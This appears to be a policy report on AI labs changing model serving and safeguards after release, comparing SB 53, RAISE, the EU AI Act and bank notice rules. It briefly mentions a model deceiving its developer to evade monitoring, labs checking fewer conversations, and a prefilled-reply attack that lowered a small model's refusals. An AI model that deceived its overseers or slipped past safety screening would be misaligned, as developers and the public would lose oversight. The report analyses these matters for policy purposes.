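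Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, explain how Anthropic achieved the saving. In an intermediate design, a cheap classifier screened every conversation and passed about 10% of them to a second classifier that cost three times as much to run. The total cost was 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43%, of running the expensive classifier on everything. The final design screens all traffic with a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces while writing its answer. Anthropic's testers found fewer serious weaknesses in this cheaper design than in the older systems.

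Cunningham and colleagues admit that the earlier system's overhead and mistaken refusals "limited the deployment viability". Other safeguards are still expensive. *Exstill* (2026), a technical survey of them, reports that OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use it with tools, and that OpenAI calls the computing cost significant.

A lab short of chips could free some up by checking fewer conversations. Customers would hardly complain, because they would get faster answers and fewer mistaken refusals. The fear of losing customers therefore gives a lab little reason to keep these safeguards.

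### What triggers a report?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to report, so large labs help to decide which of their own changes they must report.

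Changing only the serving configuration would probably not count as a substantial modification. The law defines a frontier model by the computing used to train it, including fine-tuning and "other material modifications". Lowering the default reasoning effort or changing the router does not change the trained model. Quantization is harder to classify because it alters the stored weights, but a lab could argue that the modification is not substantial if test scores barely move. The report must cover matters such as intended uses and, for large developers, assessments of catastrophic risk. The list of required contents does not mention precision or reasoning effort.

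Two other duties could matter more. Large developers must comply with their own frameworks, and they must not make materially misleading statements about how they do so. The law excuses such statements if they were reasonable and made in good faith. If a lab's framework promised that a classifier would screen every conversation for help with biological weapons, the lab would break the law by secretly screening only half. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the possible savings.

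The law also concerns catastrophes, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. The lower default effort in Claude Code fell far below that threshold. Nor is a serving change a "critical safety incident", which covers events such as deaths after a loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), its transparency report mirrors California's and has the same trigger. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that, as in California, the lab must state in its framework which modifications require disclosure. For changes to a served model, the biggest difference from California's law may be a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services.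 *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that this office can make rules, so it might one day specify whether "substantially modified" includes a change in precision or safeguards.

Illinois uses the same idea in SB 315 and does not define "substantial", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. But from 2028 it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to examine whether they have complied with the section on safety frameworks, according to DLA Piper (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says auditors will also assess the company's internal controls. An auditor could check whether the lab applied its own test for substantial modifications and kept its promised classifiers running, but the audit might come months after a change.

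Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* calls the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models the closest parallel to California's. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Article 55 also requires providers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. These duties continue after release, so a lab that weakened a model's refusals might have to reassess the risk and revise its documents, though the public would not necessarily see them.

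A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Labs that sign it send the AI Office a report on each of these models and update the report if they have reason to think their argument that the risks are acceptable no longer holds. The code's examples of changes that could prompt an update include further training, new tools and more inference computing. A cut in inference computing is not among them, but it could also require an update if it made the model materially less safe.

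| Law | What triggers a new report or update | Would a serving change alone? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A new or "substantially modified" model | Probably not |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | Probably not, unless new rules say so |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | Probably not, but an auditor might find it |
| EU AI Act and code | Outdated documents, or a weaker case that the risks are acceptable | Mainly if it makes the model materially less safe |

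### What labs disclose in system cards

Labs usually publish their safety tests in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and can also serve as the report these US laws require. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is unusually clear about which of the two products each test used. Both have the same weights, but Fable has extra safeguards.

The same card shows how much safety can depend on the configuration. The model had become worse at handling some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic dealt with most of these problems by editing the system prompt in its Claude app. Developers who use the API write their own system prompts, so they would not automatically get the improvement. Shortening the app's prompt later to save tokens could also undo it.

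Anthropic recorded one serving change in the card two days after release. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article about the launch, explains that the "secret sabotage" accusation was about a silent limit Anthropic had set to make Fable 5 less helpful to people building advanced AI. The revised safeguard sends such requests to an Opus model instead and notifies people using Anthropic's apps.

Most changelog entries in system cards are more routine. In February 2026 Anthropic corrected scores, wording and links in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. In April it corrected model names and removed a misattributed quotation from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. These entries keep the document accurate about the original tests, but they don't describe how Anthropic is serving the model now.

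Reflection AI says it serves the 4-bit version of Beam, but the 88.9% refusal rate in its report's opening summary is for the 16-bit version. The two versions' rates differ by only 0.4 points, and readers can see this because the company published results for all three precisions. Other labs could do the same at little cost.

### Should labs have to disclose serving changes?

The best argument for requiring labs to disclose changes is that nobody outside the lab is likely to notice if a change makes the model less safe. Customers who can spot a wrong answer still can't see that the model answered a stranger's dangerous request. Published safety results also lose much of their value if a lab can change the model's configuration the next day without saying so.

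A duty to report every change would work badly, however. Labs update their serving software constantly, and most updates don't affect safety. Regulators who received hundreds of notices a month could easily miss an important one. Reports could also reveal a lab's cost-saving methods to competitors and show attackers which conversations it screens less closely. California's law already lets developers redact trade secrets and security information if they describe and justify the redaction and keep the full text for five years.

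A narrower duty could depend on a change's measured effects instead of its type, since neither the number of bits nor the quality of ordinary answers reliably predicts how refusals will change. The lab would log every change privately for auditors and run a fixed safety test before each significant one. It would report publicly only if it reduced its screening or if refusals fell by more than, say, three percentage points. Detecting a fall from 89% to 86% takes about 1,900 prompts per run, by the same formula as for success rates. A run would cost about $65 at 3.4 cents per answer, the serving cost in the earlier contract example.

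The choice of prompts would matter more than the cost. Qwen2.5-3B got worse when Kaya wrote the start of its reply but not when given ordinary jailbreak prompts, so a lab that tested only with ordinary jailbreak prompts would have found nothing to report.

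## How would a bank be treated if it did the same?

Banks, like AI labs, can change a service after a customer signs up, and they save money by providing less. A bank that raises a fee or tightens a limit usually has to warn its customers weeks beforehand, while US labs mostly do not have to. But banking rules cover prices and limits much more than quality. A bank that cuts call-centre staff and keeps customers waiting longer may not have to tell anyone, and lowering a model's reasoning effort is closer to that than to raising a fee or tightening a limit.

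### What a bank has to announce

US credit card companies must give 45 days' written notice of a significant change to an account's terms, such as a higher interest rate or a new annual fee. This rule is part of Regulation Z and was still in force in July 2026, according to *Subsequent disclosure requirements* in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Labs rely on clauses that reserve the right to change their terms, but a card company can't use such a clause to avoid the wait, because accepting it doesn't count as agreeing to a particular change. Cardholders can also reject some changes, including many new fees, though the company may then stop them from making new purchases.

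Regulation E requires a bank to give customers 21 days' notice before it raises fees, increases their liability, offers fewer kinds of electronic transfer or sets stricter limits on transfers, according to eCFR's *Change in terms notice; error resolution notice*. For deposit accounts, the notice period is 30 days, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Subsequent disclosures*. The branch-closure statute published by govinfo requires a bank to write to customers 90 days before closing a branch and to send its regulator detailed reasons with supporting figures, but the regulator can't use this law to stop the closure.

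The EU's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015) requires banks to give customers two months' notice of changes to payment-account contracts and lets them reject the changes. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 set the same notice period under the heading *Framework contracts*. The EU is replacing its directive, and the European Commission's 2023 proposal, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Changes in conditions of the framework contract* (2023), kept the two-month period.

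| Change | Notice | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| US credit card terms | 45 days | Closing the account; rates that follow a public index |
| US deposit account terms | 30 days | Interest rates on variable-rate accounts |
| US electronic transfer terms | 21 days | Urgent security measures |
| Closing a US branch | 90 days | Cash machines; moves within the neighbourhood |
| EU and UK payment-account terms | Two months | Some interest and exchange rates |

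The gaps in the notice rules matter most when the price stays the same and the customer gets less. The official commentary in the CFPB's *Change in terms notice; error resolution notice* allows a bank to close some of its cash machines without notice. According to Experian's *What to Do if Your Credit Card Issuer Changes Your Account Terms*, card companies may not have to give 45 days' notice before changing a card's benefits.

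Banks' notice periods would also be awkward for software. Under a 45-day rule, Anthropic would have had to announce the lower default effort in Claude Code by 18 January 2026 to introduce it on 4 March. It reversed the change after 34 days, so the notice period would have been longer than the change itself. A notice rule also would not have helped with an accidental fault like the memory bug.

### Capital One's two savings accounts

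Capital One, a large US bank, advertised its 360 Savings account as paying one of the country's best savings rates. In 2019 it introduced a nearly identical account, 360 Performance Savings. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) alleged that the new account came to pay 4.35% while the old one paid 0.3%, according to American Banker's *CFPB drops lawsuit against Capital One*. On savings of $10,000, that is $30 a year instead of $435.

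Regulation DD, the rule on deposit accounts, did not require a warning, because it exempts changes in variable interest rates. Customers could look up their rate, which is much easier than measuring a model's reasoning. Even so, Quartz's *Capital One $425 million savings settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 75% of the affected customers stayed in the old account. Many AI subscribers would presumably also stay after a cut that is harder to see.

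The CFPB sued Capital One for deception on 14 January 2025. Six weeks later, after a change of administration, it dropped the case in a way that bars it from bringing the same claims again (CFPB, *Capital One, National Association, and Capital One Financial Corporation*). Customers and several states continued to pursue their claims. The settlement requires Capital One to pay $425 million and match the rates on the two accounts (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Helps Secure $425 Million Capital One Settlement*, 2026). A judge gave final approval in April (Mealey's, *Capital One’s $425M Settlement Granted Final Approval In Consumer Fraud MDL*, 2026).

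The California Attorney General estimates that the low rate saved Capital One nearly $3 billion. If so, the bank repaid about 14% of its savings and kept roughly $2.5 billion, before legal costs. A bank can evidently profit from quietly giving existing customers a worse deal, even if it is caught and has to repay some of the money. Capital One disputed the CFPB's accusations.

### Licences, examiners and ombudsmen

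A bank needs a licence to take deposits, so regulators can do much more to punish it than order refunds. In 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, after staff had opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. The cap lasted more than seven years. No US regulator has a similar power to stop a lab from growing because it treated its subscribers badly.

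Examiners also see evidence that customers can't. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, assigns resident examiners to the largest ones. These examiners can ask for internal messages, test results and complaint records without suing. Banks must also keep evidence for two years that they followed the US notice rules. A subscriber who suspects a lab of lowering its model's effort would have to sue and survive a motion to dismiss before obtaining similar records, if the lab had kept them.

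The UK regulates quality more directly. Under the Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, financial firms must "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". They have to avoid causing foreseeable harm, check that each product still offers fair value, and monitor customers' outcomes. A bank that kept its fee and cut the service would have to justify the result to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), even if its contract allowed the cut. When the Duty took effect, the FCA told banks with the lowest savings rates to explain why they were fair value, so it would probably have questioned Capital One's two accounts much sooner had they been offered in Britain.

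Customers can't sue for a breach of the Duty itself, but they can complain free of charge to the Financial Ombudsman Service, whose decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. This suits small losses, like the $23 that a $200-a-month subscriber might have lost in the earlier Claude Code example, because nobody has to hire a lawyer or organize a class action.

British regulators also punish banks for faults. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, partly so it could stop paying its former owner, Lloyds, to run the old one. The new system failed, many customers could not use their accounts properly, and service did not return to normal until December. TSB paid £32.7 million in redress, and regulators later fined it £48.65 million. A regulator also fined its former chief information officer £81,620. Being locked out of a bank account is usually more serious than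 getting bad code from a chatbot. Still, Anthropic mentioned no refunds in its notices about its 2025 serving faults.

### When a bank changes its own models

Banks use statistical models to predict, for example, which borrowers will default. In April 2026 US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on these models with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It recommends that banks test each model before first use, keep an inventory of their models, document them adequately, and monitor whether their performance deteriorates. It also says that experts independent enough to object should review each model, and that how often they repeat the checks should depend partly on how much the model changes. A lab that followed this advice would have someone outside the team that manages serving costs check each cheaper configuration before customers got it.

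The Federal Reserve states that the new guidance is not enforceable and that supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced plans to ask for information on how banks use generative AI and agents, which could lead to new guidance. Meanwhile, the OCC has indicated that banks may consider using such systems more for material financial decisions, according to Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026).

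The EU is stricter about models that determine how much capital a bank needs, meaning how much of its funding must come from shareholders. Banks want these models to show low risk, because they can then operate with less capital. A bank needs its supervisor's permission to make a material change to such a model. Under rules adopted in 2014, a change was material if, among other tests, it reduced a banking group's total risk-weighted credit exposures by at least 1.5%. This test therefore applies to changes that benefit the bank. A similar rule for labs could require an independent quality check whenever a change cut the computing per answer by more than, say, 10%, and it would not have to list every setting that might be involved.

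### Fewer examiners in 2026

The CFPB has done much less to enforce its rules since 2025. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a December 2026 report by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the bureau had closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. It had started one new enforcement case under its new priorities; historically, it started between 8 and 56 a year. Its staff shrank by almost 40% between January 2025 and July 2026.

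Gillison (2026), in *US consumer watchdog examiners adopt lighter touch amid pressure and threats*, reports that the CFPB selected about 70 companies for examination in 2026, half the usual number. More than half of the spring examinations ended in an expedited review, meaning examiners had found at most minor problems. Such reviews used to be rare, because the bureau chooses companies it considers risky. Former officials told Gillison that examiners might be overlooking serious violations, and the administration argues that oversight had become too onerous. The bureau also wants to cut its workforce by 67%, but a judge has paused mass layoffs until the Senate confirms a new director, according to Berry (2026), in *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*.

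The notice periods remain law, and other regulators still examine banks. But a US bank that breaks a consumer rule now has less reason to expect a federal case. The Capital One settlement suggests that state officials and private lawsuits can replace only part of the CFPB's work.

### Window dressing at the end of the quarter

Even closely supervised banks can make themselves look safer when they report their balance sheets. Many banks borrow through repos, in which they sell securities for cash and agree to buy them back, often the next day. A bank can let some of these deals lapse just before the reporting date and resume them a few days later. This practice, known as window dressing, makes the bank appear to have less debt than it had for most of the quarter.

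In a 2015 paper for the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, Benjamin Munyan estimated that non-US banks withdrew an average of $170 billion from one large US repo market at the end of every quarter, about a tenth of that market. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2010 that 18 large banks had cut their repo borrowing at quarter-ends by an average of 42% from its peak in the same quarter. That figure exaggerates the problem, since anything that fluctuates will usually end a quarter below its peak.

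Lehman Brothers went further and recorded some of its borrowing as sales. Accountants normally treat a repo as a loan, so the securities stay on the borrower's balance sheet. In transactions called Repo 105, Lehman handed over securities worth at least 105% of the cash it received, more than usual, and argued that the larger amount allowed it to record a sale. It used the cash to pay off other debts just before the quarter ended, then borrowed again to buy the securities back.

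The court-appointed examiner Anton Valukas found that these deals removed about $50 billion from Lehman's balance sheet at the end of May 2008. They lowered its reported net leverage, a measure of assets relative to capital, from 13.9 to 12.1. Lehman told neither investors nor the government about them, although federal officials had been monitoring it on site since March. On-site monitors evidently help only if they find out what to ask about. Lehman went bankrupt that September.

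Averages are much harder to manipulate than single-day figures. Suppose a bank with $1 trillion of assets sheds $100 billion for the last five days of a 90-day quarter. Its quarter-end figure falls by 10%, but its daily average falls by less than 0.6%. In 2024 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, proposed using averages instead of year-end figures when it assesses which banks are most important to the financial system.

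A lab could window-dress a quality test in the same way. Suppose its model solves 80% of tasks at full effort and 77% at reduced effort, and the lab restores full effort for one day a month. A customer who always tests on that day will measure about 80%, but one who spreads the same tasks evenly over a 30-day month should expect a score of 77.1%. The monthly test in the earlier sample contract would work better if the customer ran about 100 tasks a day instead of all 3,000 at once.

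Labs publish most of their quality and safety scores on launch day, the most predictable date. Repeating the tests at random times afterwards would give customers a better idea of what they are getting.

### How banking rules reach AI labs

Banks buy AI services, and regulators hold them responsible for what their suppliers do. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must contain precise performance targets, rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and an exit plan for the bank or firm. The supplier must also report developments that might materially affect its ability to meet the agreed targets.

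These requirements give a bank a good reason to demand the quality clause that most lab contracts lack. Suppose a bank uses Claude to check payments for fraud. If the contract specifies how many test cases Claude must judge correctly, Anthropic would have to warn the bank about a cost-cutting change that might make Claude miss that target. Anthropic would not have to give that warning if the contract specified only uptime. DORA requires banks to negotiate about performance but doesn't specify how to measure the quality of an AI model's answers.

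EU supervisors can also inspect suppliers they designate as critical to the financial system. In November 2025 they designated the first 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Since more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through those three companies' marketplaces, many banks may be buying Claude from a supervised supplier. But the supervisors look mainly at outages, security and dependence on a few providers, so they might not notice a change in reasoning effort.

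In the United States, the Federal Reserve recommends that banks validate suppliers' models and monitor their accuracy, even when the supplier keeps the code secret. The guidance excludes generative AI, so a bank that uses Claude must decide for itself how much of it to follow. The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) reports that regulators have signalled closer scrutiny of lenders' use of AI.

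Other customers might benefit if a lab built notices and logs for its bank customers and then offered them to everyone. The lab could also give banks a separate, better-monitored service and cut costs elsewhere.

### Do the reasons for regulating banks apply to AI?

Governments supervise banks closely mainly because a bank failure can do enormous damage. Depositors may keep their life savings in one bank, and the US government insures up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so taxpayers have an interest in how much risk the bank takes. An AI subscriber usually risks a month's fee, or a year's if they paid in advance, so governments have little reason to impose bank-style capital rules on labs to protect subscribers.

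Bank failures can also spread, because banks owe one another money and frightened depositors may withdraw from healthy banks too. A decline in one lab's model doesn't make a competitor's worse, but a single change can affect every customer of the same model within hours. If many banks used that model to detect fraud, they might all start missing the same kinds of fraud on the same day. About half of the businesses in Ramp's data that paid OpenAI or Anthropic paid both, which gives them some protection if they can quickly move the affected work to the other lab.

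People also need banks to receive wages and pay rent, and few could manage without payments for a week. Most people could manage without a chatbot, though a company whose AI agents handle its customer service or write its software might struggle. This argument for regulation will become stronger if more companies depend on AI without keeping a practical alternative.

Banking's notice rules, by contrast, protect customers who can't easily monitor or negotiate the terms of what they buy, a problem that is at least as bad with AI. This makes the case for borrowing banks' rules on notice and records stronger than the case for licensing labs. A practical version might let labs announce most changes on the day they make them, but require them to keep a dated log of the settings used to run their models for two years. The log would cost little and would give customers, auditors and courts evidence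 they now lack.

| | AI lab | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Often none in the US; required in the EU if a change does more than minor harm to consumers | Usually 21 to 90 days for listed changes, but often none for lower quality |
| Supervision | No routine checks of service quality; some audits and oversight under AI safety laws | Licence and regular examinations, with resident examiners at the largest US banks |
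| Records | No general duty to keep a history of serving settings | Two years of evidence that the bank followed US notice rules |
| Redress | Courts or arbitration, and sometimes a voluntary usage reset | Courts and complaint bodies, including a free ombudsman in the UK |
| Penalties | Damages, refunds and fines under general consumer law; separate fines under safety laws | Refunds and fines, removal of managers, limits on growth or loss of the licence |
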